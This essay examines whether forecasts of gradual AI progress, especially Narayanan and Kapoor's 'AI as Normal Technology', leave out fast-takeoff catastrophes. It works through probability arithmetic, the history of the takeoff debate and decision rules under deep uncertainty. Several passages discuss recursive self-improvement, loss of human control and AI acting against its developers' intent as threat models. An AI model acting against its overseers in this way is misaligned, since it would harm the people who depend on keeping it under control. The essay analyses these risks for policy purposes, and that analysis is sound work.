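# Whether forecasts of gradual AI progress leave out the catastrophes people fear most

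## What is in dispute, and what "gradual" can mean

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard artificial intelligence (AI) as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades, because firms, laws and habits have to change before a new technology has much effect. They also expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their view, the normal technology thesis for short, is partly a description of today's AI, partly a prediction and partly advice to governments.

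Other people think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, is likely enough and near enough to dominate policy. The best-known group in this superintelligence camp is the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation that published the scenario "AI 2027" in the same month as the essay. Its members expect AI to take over AI research and produce better AI, which then does that research better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the very rapid growth in capability that might result is called an intelligence explosion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's summer 2025 reply to the essay, puts the start of the loop 2 to 10 years away. It says the resulting models would make the essay's calculations about what AI cannot do "moot".

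This camp's main charge is that the thesis is reassuring only if two conditions hold. The first is that there is no fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. The second is that AI systems do not act on their own where the stakes are high. If both hold, auditing, monitoring and ordinary safety engineering may well be enough. The AI Futures Project grants that such controls "might work indefinitely" with AI that stays "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". But people who fear a catastrophe fear it because they expect one of the conditions to fail, so the camp argues that a thesis that assumes both cannot reassure them.

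### The arithmetic of a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what happens if some condition holds. The forecaster may state the condition, as the engineer did, or leave it unstated. To see what such a forecast is worth to someone worried about catastrophe, write C for a catastrophe from AI and F for a fast takeoff. Then

P(C) = P(C|F)P(F) + P(C|not F)P(not F)

P(C) is the probability of catastrophe, P(F) is the probability of a fast takeoff, and P(C|F) is the probability of catastrophe if a fast takeoff happens. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so people disagree only about the values to put into it. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody in the debate has proposed them.

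| P(F) | P(C given F) | P(C given not F) | P(C) | Share of P(C) that lies in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.0218 | about 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.0022 | about 9% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0200 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 10% |

If fast takeoff has a one-in-ten chance, it contributes 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the total risk, and the gradual world contributes 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0018. Fast takeoff then accounts for about 92% of the danger, even though it is the less likely outcome. If its chance is only one in a thousand, the contributions are 0.0002 and roughly 0.002, and fast takeoff accounts for about 9%. The risk within the gradual world is 0.002 in both cases. With these conditional probabilities, most of the danger comes from fast takeoff whenever its probability, P(F), is above about 1%.

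Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the gradual world is zero, a stronger claim than Narayanan and Kapoor make. With P(F) still at one in ten, the total chance of catastrophe falls only from 0.0218 to 0.02. A defender of the thesis therefore has to show both that gradual AI is safe and that a fast takeoff is very unlikely or would do little harm (as in the bottom row of the table, where a fast takeoff is no more dangerous than its absence).

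Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the "median outcome" and attach no probabilities to it. A forecast of the median can be exactly right whether P(F) is 0.10 or 0.001. They also argue that nobody has good grounds for such probabilities, which raises the question of how to decide without them. But doubt about the numbers applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so it doesn't justify treating P(F) as zero.

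The same equation applies to the other condition, with F now standing for AI systems making high-stakes decisions on their own. The safety of a world where they do not is again only part of the answer. A small P(F) is probably harder to defend here, because companies build autonomous agents on purpose.

### Argued or presupposed

Whether the thesis supplies the missing argument is a matter on which its text allows two readings.

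Narayanan and Kapoor say they reject fast takeoff and offer reasons to expect limits on the speed of AI research. They add that their case for slow effects would survive "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from putting it to use. In the equation, the limits on research support a small P(F), and the point about use supports a small P(C|F). A critic may find either argument weak, but that would be an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

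Other passages fit better with the idea that Narayanan and Kapoor assume there will be no fast takeoff. They describe their aim as stating a worldview "rather than defending a proposition". Because they reject fast takeoff, they see no need to imagine a world beyond the one they sketch, in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people still control it. They leave military AI out of the analysis. Their answer to misalignment, which is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user, also rests partly on an assumption. They say such fears often presume autonomous systems without human oversight, whereas they expect human control to remain central. This is a good answer if human control does remain central, but that is itself a forecast, and it is the one the superintelligence camp disputes.

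On the presupposing reading, the thesis could be entirely correct and the charge would still stand. On the arguing reading, whether the charge stands depends on how good the arguments against F are and whether they concern the same F that the critics have in mind. The second question is harder than it looks because the two sides use "gradual" to mean different things.

### Three senses of "gradual"

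Someone who calls AI progress gradual may mean that capabilities improve without sudden jumps, that progress takes a long time, or that society adopts AI slowly, however quickly laboratories develop it. A person can consistently believe any one of these and deny the other two.

Smoothness is the sense of "gradual" most easily confused with slowness. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that even a fast takeoff could be continuous. A quantity that doubles every month grows without jumps, yet after two years it is nearly 17 million times as large. The 2025 camps agree on smoothness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a gradually growing part in AI research, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project replied that there are "no discontinuities in our model" either, and borrowed a comparison with the face of Mount Everest,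 which is continuous but still a bad place to ski.

People have time to learn from mistakes if AI progress is slow in calendar time. CeSIA illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its rules. Today, developers who learn of a new jailbreak can block it in the next version of the model, and they could keep doing this in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a system might become too powerful to modify safely before its developers had a patch ready, so they would have to find every serious flaw beforehand. This could happen even if progress were perfectly smooth, because it could still be faster than developers could work.

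Slow diffusion concerns a different stage, the spread of a technology through society and the changes in habits, firms and rules that its use requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive claim is that diffusion has its own pace, which a breakthrough in the laboratory does little to change. Someone who believes this can accept very rapid progress in AI research and still expect the economy to look much the same ten years later.

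### The takeoff debate from 1965 to 2021

These senses became confused with one another over half a century of argument. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

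The argument gives a reason to expect a loop but doesn't establish how long each turn takes, which largely determines whether progress explodes or stalls. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never reaches two years, so any number of redesigns fits within two years. If the easy improvements come first and each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, the tenth arrives after 1,023 years.

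In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for the most abrupt kind of takeoff, by which Yudkowsky meant one lasting weeks or hours. The reading-group post *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Yudkowsky's core argument that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or go foom, and that progress at a human pace is the least likely result. The intuition is that steady progress would require every redesign to take about as long as the one before, which would be a coincidence.

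Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and continue the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that such cycles are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy by much.

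Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

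Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input for the next round, and that Engelbart's loop was too weak in this respect. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, because Engelbart's tools helped human researchers, who stayed as clever and as few as before, whereas the loop in dispute has AI replacing the researchers. The case is therefore stronger evidence against one small team pulling ahead of everybody than against a general acceleration. Hanson's other main point, that copying between rivals and leaks of information keep winners from getting too far ahead, also concerns a single team's lead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later history of the quarrel, says Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people building on one another's inventions. Both revolutions changed nearly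 everything, and Hanson too expected change to be very fast in the end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff as the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence and classifies it by how long it takes. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The 2025 camps argue about a "fast" takeoff lasting months or a few years, which would count as moderate on this scale. Other writers used different thresholds. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the debate took place, calls a takeoff "soft" if the system improves itself over years or decades. One reason it gives for this pace is that an AI might depend on feedback from the real world, which arrives only in real time. Narayanan and Kapoor later emphasized the same limit.

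Four years after Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic output instead of elapsed time to define takeoff speed. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes two ways AI might arrive, as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration spread across many. A takeoff is slow, by his definition, if a four-year doubling of world output ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

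At 3% growth a year, roughly the recent pace, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. CeSIA says Christiano's slow takeoff is "by no means" slow, and Christiano expected it to run its course within a few years, much faster than electrification.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI first. He argues that this version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power, so the world will have changed beyond recognition by the time the most powerful systems arrive. But he concludes only that a slow takeoff is more likely, and someone can accept that while still giving a fast one a substantial chance. If, for illustration, a gradualist puts P(F)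 at one third and keeps the other figures from the top row of the table, 98% of the danger lies in F.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in September 2021 that there is always an earlier, slightly worse version of a technology, and that it often does nothing. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so but produced no useful power. A technology can approach a threshold smoothly and still have its effects appear all at once after crossing it. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output near its usual trend until very shortly before the end, in which case growth statistics would give no warning.

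A weaker version of this worry does not depend on a threshold. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest, and points out that a small part can grow for a long time before it has much effect on the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it is about 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, but grows by only 79% over the previous four years, which include the year before the starting point. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

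The example also shows that slow diffusion makes a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, more likely if a much stronger AI system is on its way. The more slowly ordinary AI spreads through the economy, the less likely output is to double over four years before that system arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion only because they expect no such system to arrive suddenly, and no year in which world output doubles.

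The three senses of "gradual" affect the equation differently. Smoothness by itself changes none of the terms, since test scores could rise steadily whether P(F) is high or low. Evidence that the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence would take decades directly lowers P(F), the probability that this climb is fast. Slow diffusion affects P(C|F). If laboratories race ahead while hospitals, banks and ministries follow a generation later, a fast takeoff might do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on this argument. It is a good argument where the harm requires wide adoption, but it is much weaker for a danger that begins inside an AI company. As the AI Futures Project points out, the staff there are skilled users of AI, regulation is light, and nothing in particular stops them from using the newest model at once.

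## 1951 to 2024: how to decide when most of the expected harm lies in unlikely futures

Suppose a government accepts that AI will probably develop gradually, but that most of the expected harm comes from the small chance that it won't. Whether the government should prepare for the likely future or the dangerous one depends on what each policy would do in both, and on the rule it uses to weigh the results. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the rules for such decisions decades ago, for problems unrelated to AI.

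The table below sets out a simple version of the choice, using illustrative numbers. In the normal future, AI spreads slowly and people stay in control, while in the fast future there is a fast takeoff. Each loss includes the policy's own downsides and the harm it fails to prevent. "Restrict AI" means limiting who may develop and release powerful systems. "Open resilience" means leaving development open and preparing society to absorb shocks. "Shared measures" are modest steps that would be useful in either future, with a trigger for stricter ones if agreed warning signs appear.

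| Policy | Loss in normal future | Loss in fast future | Regret in normal future | Regret in fast future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | 10 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Open resilience | 2 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Shared measures with a trigger | 4 | 70 | 2 | 30 |

### Rules with a probability and rules without one

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each policy, the decision-maker multiplies the value, or utility, of every possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the highest total. If outcomes are measured as losses instead, the best policy has the lowest expected loss. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) grant that when the rule's assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent way to decide.

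If p is the probability of the fast future, the expected loss is 10 + 30p for restriction, 2 + 98p for open resilience and 4 + 66p for shared measures. Open resilience has the lowest expected loss if p is below 6.25%, shared measures if p is between 6.25% and 16.7%, and restriction if p is above that. So a government that is 90% sure of the normal future could still do worse by planning for it alone, because at p = 10% open resilience has an expected loss of 11.8, against 10.6 for shared measures.

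These thresholds come from comparing expected losses with expected savings. Shared measures lose 2 more than open resilience in the normal future and save 30 in the fast one, so they are worth having when 30p is greater than 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above 2/32. In general, if a precaution loses a in the normal future and saves b in the fast one, it is worth taking when p is above a/(a + b).

This formula depends only on the differences between the policies' losses. If all three losses in the fast future were 1,000 higher, nearly all the expected harm would lie there even when p is 5%, but the thresholds would not change and open resilience would still be the best choice. The superintelligence camp may therefore be right about where the danger lies, but to show that governments should act on it, the camp must also show that some available policy would remove enough of the danger.

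Some rules don't use p. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s called maximin, short for maximising the minimum payoff. Applied to losses, it means picking the policy whose worst loss is smallest. The worst loss here is 40 under restriction, 70 under shared measures and 100 under the remaining policy, so a government using maximin would restrict AI. It would do so even if the fast future had a one-in-a-million chance. It would also restrict AI if doing so lost 69 in the normal future instead of 10, because 69 is still less than the 70 that shared measures might lose.

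In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less extreme rule, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss there minus the smallest loss any available policy would have had. The rule is to pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the table the maximum regrets are 8 for restriction, 60 for open resilience and 30 for shared measures, so restriction is again the choice. But if restriction lost 69 in the normal future, its regret there would be 67, and shared measures would be the choice instead.

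Savage offered this as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities, and Lempert and colleagues list several faults that he found in it. It can give far too much weight to unlikely disasters, and people in a group can manipulate the result by misreporting their views. It can also make the choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose someone proposes a huge subsidy for AI, which would gain 30 in the normal future and lose 200 in the fast one. The subsidy has a maximum regret of 160, so it is not chosen. But it raises the best available result in the normal future, which increases the maximum regret of restriction from 8 to 40 and makes shared measures, at 34, the best choice.

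The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one number. They were responding partly to a well-known pattern in how people bet. Given one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this, because if red is less likely than one half, black is more likely than one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses a set of probabilities instead. The decision-maker works out the worst expected result for each option across the set, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

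If the set of probabilities for a fast takeoff runs from 1% to 20%, the worst expected losses in the table are 16 for restriction, 17.2 for shared measures and 21.6 for open resilience, so the rule selects restriction. If the set runs from 1% to 10%, the rule selects shared measures. All three policies lose more in the fast future, so each one's worst expected loss comes at the highest probability in the set. The rule is the same as expected utility when the set contains a single probability, and the same as maximin when it contains every probability from 0 to 1. Under this rule, people who disagree about the probability of a fast takeoff would have to argue about the highest probability worth taking seriously, which may be no easier to settle.

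### Policies that do tolerably in many futures

All of these rules assume somebody can list the futures and the losses in advance. For long-term problems, people disagree about the list too. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. They also see a political problem with expected utility, because each party will choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

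Their alternative, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does reasonably well across a very wide range of plausible futures. A computer generates hundreds to millions of these futures. Analysts pick a policy with small regret in most of them, search for futures in which it fails, change it and search again.

They tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. A fixed target of no increase in emissions intensity did well in many futures, but in its worst case pollution was so expensive to cut that the target destroyed economic growth in the global South. They then tested a "safety valve", which relaxed the same target if the yearly cost passed 1% of GDP. This did better, but in its worst case the valve let pollution grow in a world where people's health was very sensitive to it, and waves of epidemics followed. The safety valve had high regret in 51 of the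 2,278 futures they sampled.

The analysts use probabilities only in the last step. After finding the futures in which a policy fails, they work out how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be better. The 6.25% and 16.7% in the decision table are such thresholds. Two officials who believe p is 0.01% and 1% should choose the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Officials who believe it is 5% and 8% should choose different policies, because the 6.25% threshold falls between their estimates.

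Robust policies usually adapt as information comes in. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends building such adjustments into a policy from the start. Its safety valve loosens a rule that proves too expensive, and the trigger in the decision table would tighten rules that prove too weak.

A trigger is useful only if it goes off in time. Yudkowsky's reactor example, in which an almost critical pile of uranium produces no useful power, is a reason to doubt that it would. If the warning came too late, shared measures might lose 100 in the fast future, the same as open resilience, and they would still lose 2 more in the normal one. The choice would then be between open resilience and restriction, with the threshold at about 11.8%. The figure of 70 in the table therefore depends on a forecast of how much warning people would get.

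### What restriction does in the fast future

The figure of 40 for restriction also depends on a forecast, and a more contentious one. Restrictions might slow a dangerous project and give researchers time to make it safe, but they might also push development towards secret projects or less careful countries and leave everyone else with weaker defences. Suppose these bad effects are large enough that restriction loses 90 in the fast future instead of 40.

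Shared measures now have a smaller loss than restriction in both futures (4 against 10, and 70 against 90), so no probability can justify restriction. Maximin favours shared measures because their worst loss, 70, is the smallest of the three options. Minimax regret also favours them, since their maximum regret is 2, against 20 for restriction and 30 for open resilience. By expected loss, open resilience is still best when the probability of the worse future is below 6.25%, and shared measures are best above that.

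Smaller changes also matter. If restriction loses 60 in the fast future, it beats shared measures only when p is above 37.5%, compared with 16.7% in the original table. Minimax regret switches to shared measures once that loss passes 62, and maximin once it passes 70. What a policy does in the unlikely future matters as much as how likely that future is. Public argument about AI has concentrated on the likelihood, perhaps because it is easier to express as a single number.

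### The dismal theorem

The table has only two futures, and the worst loss in it is 100. For some catastrophes, it is hard to put an upper limit on the losses. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined this problem for global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that ignorance about extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely those outcomes are, and called his central result a "dismal theorem".

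His model asks how much consumption people should give up today in return for one extra unit, guaranteed, in the distant future. The extra unit is worth more if people then are poor. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. The value of an extra unit, its marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, people with half as much consumption value an extra unit four times as highly. Now let y be the natural logarithm of C, so that y is negative if people become poorer, and let f(y) be the probability density of each outcome. Apart from a factor for impatience, the amount worth giving up today is the expected marginal utility

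E = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

If y has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean and variance s², then E is finite. Marginal utility grows exponentially as y falls, but the probability shrinks faster, roughly as e^(−y²/2s²), so extreme outcomes add almost nothing to E.

In practice nobody knows the variance. Forecasters have to estimate it from n past observations and prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman represents by a number k. The true variance might be larger than the data suggest, so they have to average the bell curves for all the values it might have. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails, so extreme outcomes are much more likely. Far from the centre, the probability shrinks only as |y|^(−(n+k)).

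Deep in the bad tail, the quantity inside the integral therefore behaves like

e^(η|y|) / |y|^(n+k)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so E is infinite. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the expression is about 0.002 at y = −5, about 0.05 at y = −10 and about 23,000 at y = −20. The expression starts to rise once |y| passes (n + k)/η, so more observations delay the rise, but no finite number prevents it.

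An infinite answer would mean giving up everything today for a tiny improvement in the future. Weitzman avoided this by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, a kind of death for civilisation, and tying it to the value that society puts on avoiding that death. If that value is 100 times present consumption per person, and η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on this value, which nobody knows. By the theorem, for any n and k, E grows without limit as the value rises. At 1,000 times present consumption, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life.

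Weitzman objected in particular to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other risks that might be comparable to climate change, though his intuition was that none was as critical. He compared risks by how much people know about them. Astronomers have plenty of data on asteroid orbits and past collisions, whereas nobody has seen the planet respond to so much greenhouse gas so quickly. A fast takeoff is at least as troubling as climate change by the same test, because there are no past cases.

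### Nordhaus's reply

At y = −20 in the example above, consumption is about two billionths of today's level. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate policy, thought that a theorem about such outcomes needed assumptions too strong to guide policy. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), a draft that preceded a published article, uses building rules near an earthquake fault as an example. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might mean building no closer than 100 metres. Planners could then consider the worst in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years and over still longer periods. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the tail does not matter much. If it settles slowly, there is "weak tail dominance", and planners can find an answer only by looking far into the tail. The dismal theorem describes "strong tail dominance", in which the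 distance never settles.

Strong dominance requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus pointed out that a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

The tail also has to be fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. In a simplified version of the model, Nordhaus let the probability density of very low consumption, c, shrink as c^k. Here, a higher k means a thinner tail. Marginal utility is c^(−α), where α measures aversion to risk, and its expected value is finite if α is less than k + 1. To estimate k, he collected data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of country-years, so disasters were fairly common, but most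 of his estimates of k were between 2.3 and 4.5. With k = 3, expected marginal utility is infinite only if α is at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

This is good evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe that strikes every country at once, since each country in the data had a functioning world to trade with and borrow from. A sample of surviving countries also could not include the outcome people fear from superintelligence.

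Nordhaus's objection about policy applies to AI more directly. The dismal theorem gives an expected value for the future as a whole and doesn't compare policies. If the worst asteroids would destroy everything and nobody could stop them, they would dominate the expected loss but wouldn't affect what we should do. Similarly, if every policy in the decision table loses an extra 1,000 in the fast future, their expected losses all rise by the same amount and their ranking by expected loss stays the same.

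Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer in their views than their exchange suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011), in the same journal symposium, was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a computer model of climate and the economy and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, though under some plausible assumptions the weight given to future generations also mattered. This weak tail dominance is enough to make a median forecast a poor basis for policy by itself.

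### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Taking unlikely outcomes seriously can also go badly wrong. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He promises to bring back much more money the next day, but Pascal sensibly thinks that the larger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

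Yudkowsky had devised and named the problem two years earlier. Unlike Pascal's wager about belief in God, it involves no infinite rewards. Anyone who maximises expected utility, and whose utility has no upper limit, can be controlled by whoever promises the largest prize.

There are several ways to avoid this problem, and each has a drawback. A person can put an upper limit on utility, but the result may then depend on where the limit is, as it did with Weitzman's floor on consumption. A person can also ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This is dangerous if the same small risk comes up often, because someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times has a 63% chance of disaster. Pascal could also have kept lowering his probability that the mugger would keep his word as the promises grew, as he did when the mugger was offering money. Or he could have considered that another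 stranger was just as likely to reward him for keeping the wallet.

A claim that fast takeoff has a 10% chance may be wrong, but it is not a Pascal's mugging, because 10% is an ordinary probability and none of the thresholds in the decision table depends on an enormous stake. *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar defence in an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with one's resources. It compares work on such causes to voting, where a small chance of making a difference is a normal reason to act.

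The comparison fails if the stakes grow to include everyone who might ever live. Suppose shared measures saved 30 billion units in the fast future instead of 30. They would then be worth their cost of 2 even if the fast future had only a one in 15 billion chance of happening. The evidence about AI would hardly matter, and the argument would be the same as the mugger's. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* rewrites Bostrom's dialogue this way, using plausible claims about humanity's long future and realistic but tiny chances that an everyday action would affect it.

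### Whether anybody can supply the probability

Nine months before they published "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI. Their argument starts from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy therefore has to be able to justify the estimate to a sceptic, and they think there are only three ways to do it.

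One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases. Insurers do this with drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count. There is no such group, or reference class, for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's systems and not the ones people worry about.

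Another way is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with asteroid size, and can calculate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and human government, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

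That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor took their evidence from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The upper end of the experts' range was at least 100 times the lower end of the forecasters' range.

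A good track record does not help much either. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. So somebody could be excellent at predicting elections and still overstate rare risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

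This is the most original argument in the essay, and it is convincing against anyone who wants governments to trust a figure of 1% because of who gave it. But it doesn't support a figure of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor do list reasons why estimates might be too high. For example, people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom.

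In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defended the use of probabilities. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, argued that numbers make people accountable because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores or economic effects, but they object to forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check.

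A more serious difficulty is that a government has to do something, and whatever it does will make sense only for some probabilities. If it chooses open resilience over shared measures in the original table, it is acting as if p were below 6.25%, even if it declines to name a number. Lempert and colleagues, who also distrust precise probabilities, say that anyone who settles on a strategy has implicitly classed some futures as unimportant.

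The reply is limited because a choice implies only a range of probabilities, and that range depends on losses that people also dispute. A government that follows maximin may have no probability in mind. The reply also doesn't show that a 3% estimate is any good. But it does undermine the idea that a government can avoid relying on a forecast by leaving AI unrestricted. People who bear the risk of an unregulated technology could ask for a justification too. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions seems reasonable when the restrictions cost a great deal and fall heavily on a few people, but it is harder to defend when they cost little.

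Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", an idea they later developed into the policy programme of the 2025 essay. A reader asked in the comments whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. In the original table, open resilience is the best policy if the risk is negligible and the worst if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that restriction would do no better, since they believe that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. If they are right, the figure for restriction in the table should be 90 instead of 40, and the case against restriction no longer depends on a low probability of fast takeoff, though it does depend on a forecast of what restrictions would do in a world that nobody has seen.

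## April 2025: what "AI as Normal Technology" argues and what it takes for granted

"AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, forecasts that institutions will have time to adapt to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't lay out a formal argument, but the forecast rests on about nine premises. They defend some at length and take others for granted.

| | Premise | Support in the essay |
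|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI methods, the products built on them and their spread through society move at different speeds | Argued from evidence |
| 2 | Benefits and harms come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it | Assumed as a default |
| 3 | Deployment is slow where mistakes are costly | Argued from evidence |
| 4 | AI will spread much as electricity and computers did | Assumed as a default, with historical examples |
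| 5 | AI research has speed limits of its own | Argued briefly |
| 6 | AI will not be more capable than people who use AI | Partly true by definition, partly a prediction |
| 7 | Engineers can keep AI under control without first solving alignment | Argued from practice in other fields |
| 8 | AI will get high-stakes work only after passing easier tests, and people will oversee it | Assumed, with some argument about incentives |
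| 9 | Military AI does not overturn the forecast | Excluded by scope |

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are about how fast AI changes the economy. A critic can accept all three and still expect a catastrophe, because the other six determine whether danger also grows slowly when the economy changes slowly.

### Why the effects should be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, the development of products that use them, and people's use of those products. A new model can reach millions of users overnight, but they still have to change how they work, and their employers may have to change too. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list obstacles at every stage. Researchers cluster around fashionable methods, products prove unreliable at tasks they can do, users need time to learn, and laws and organisations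 have to adjust.

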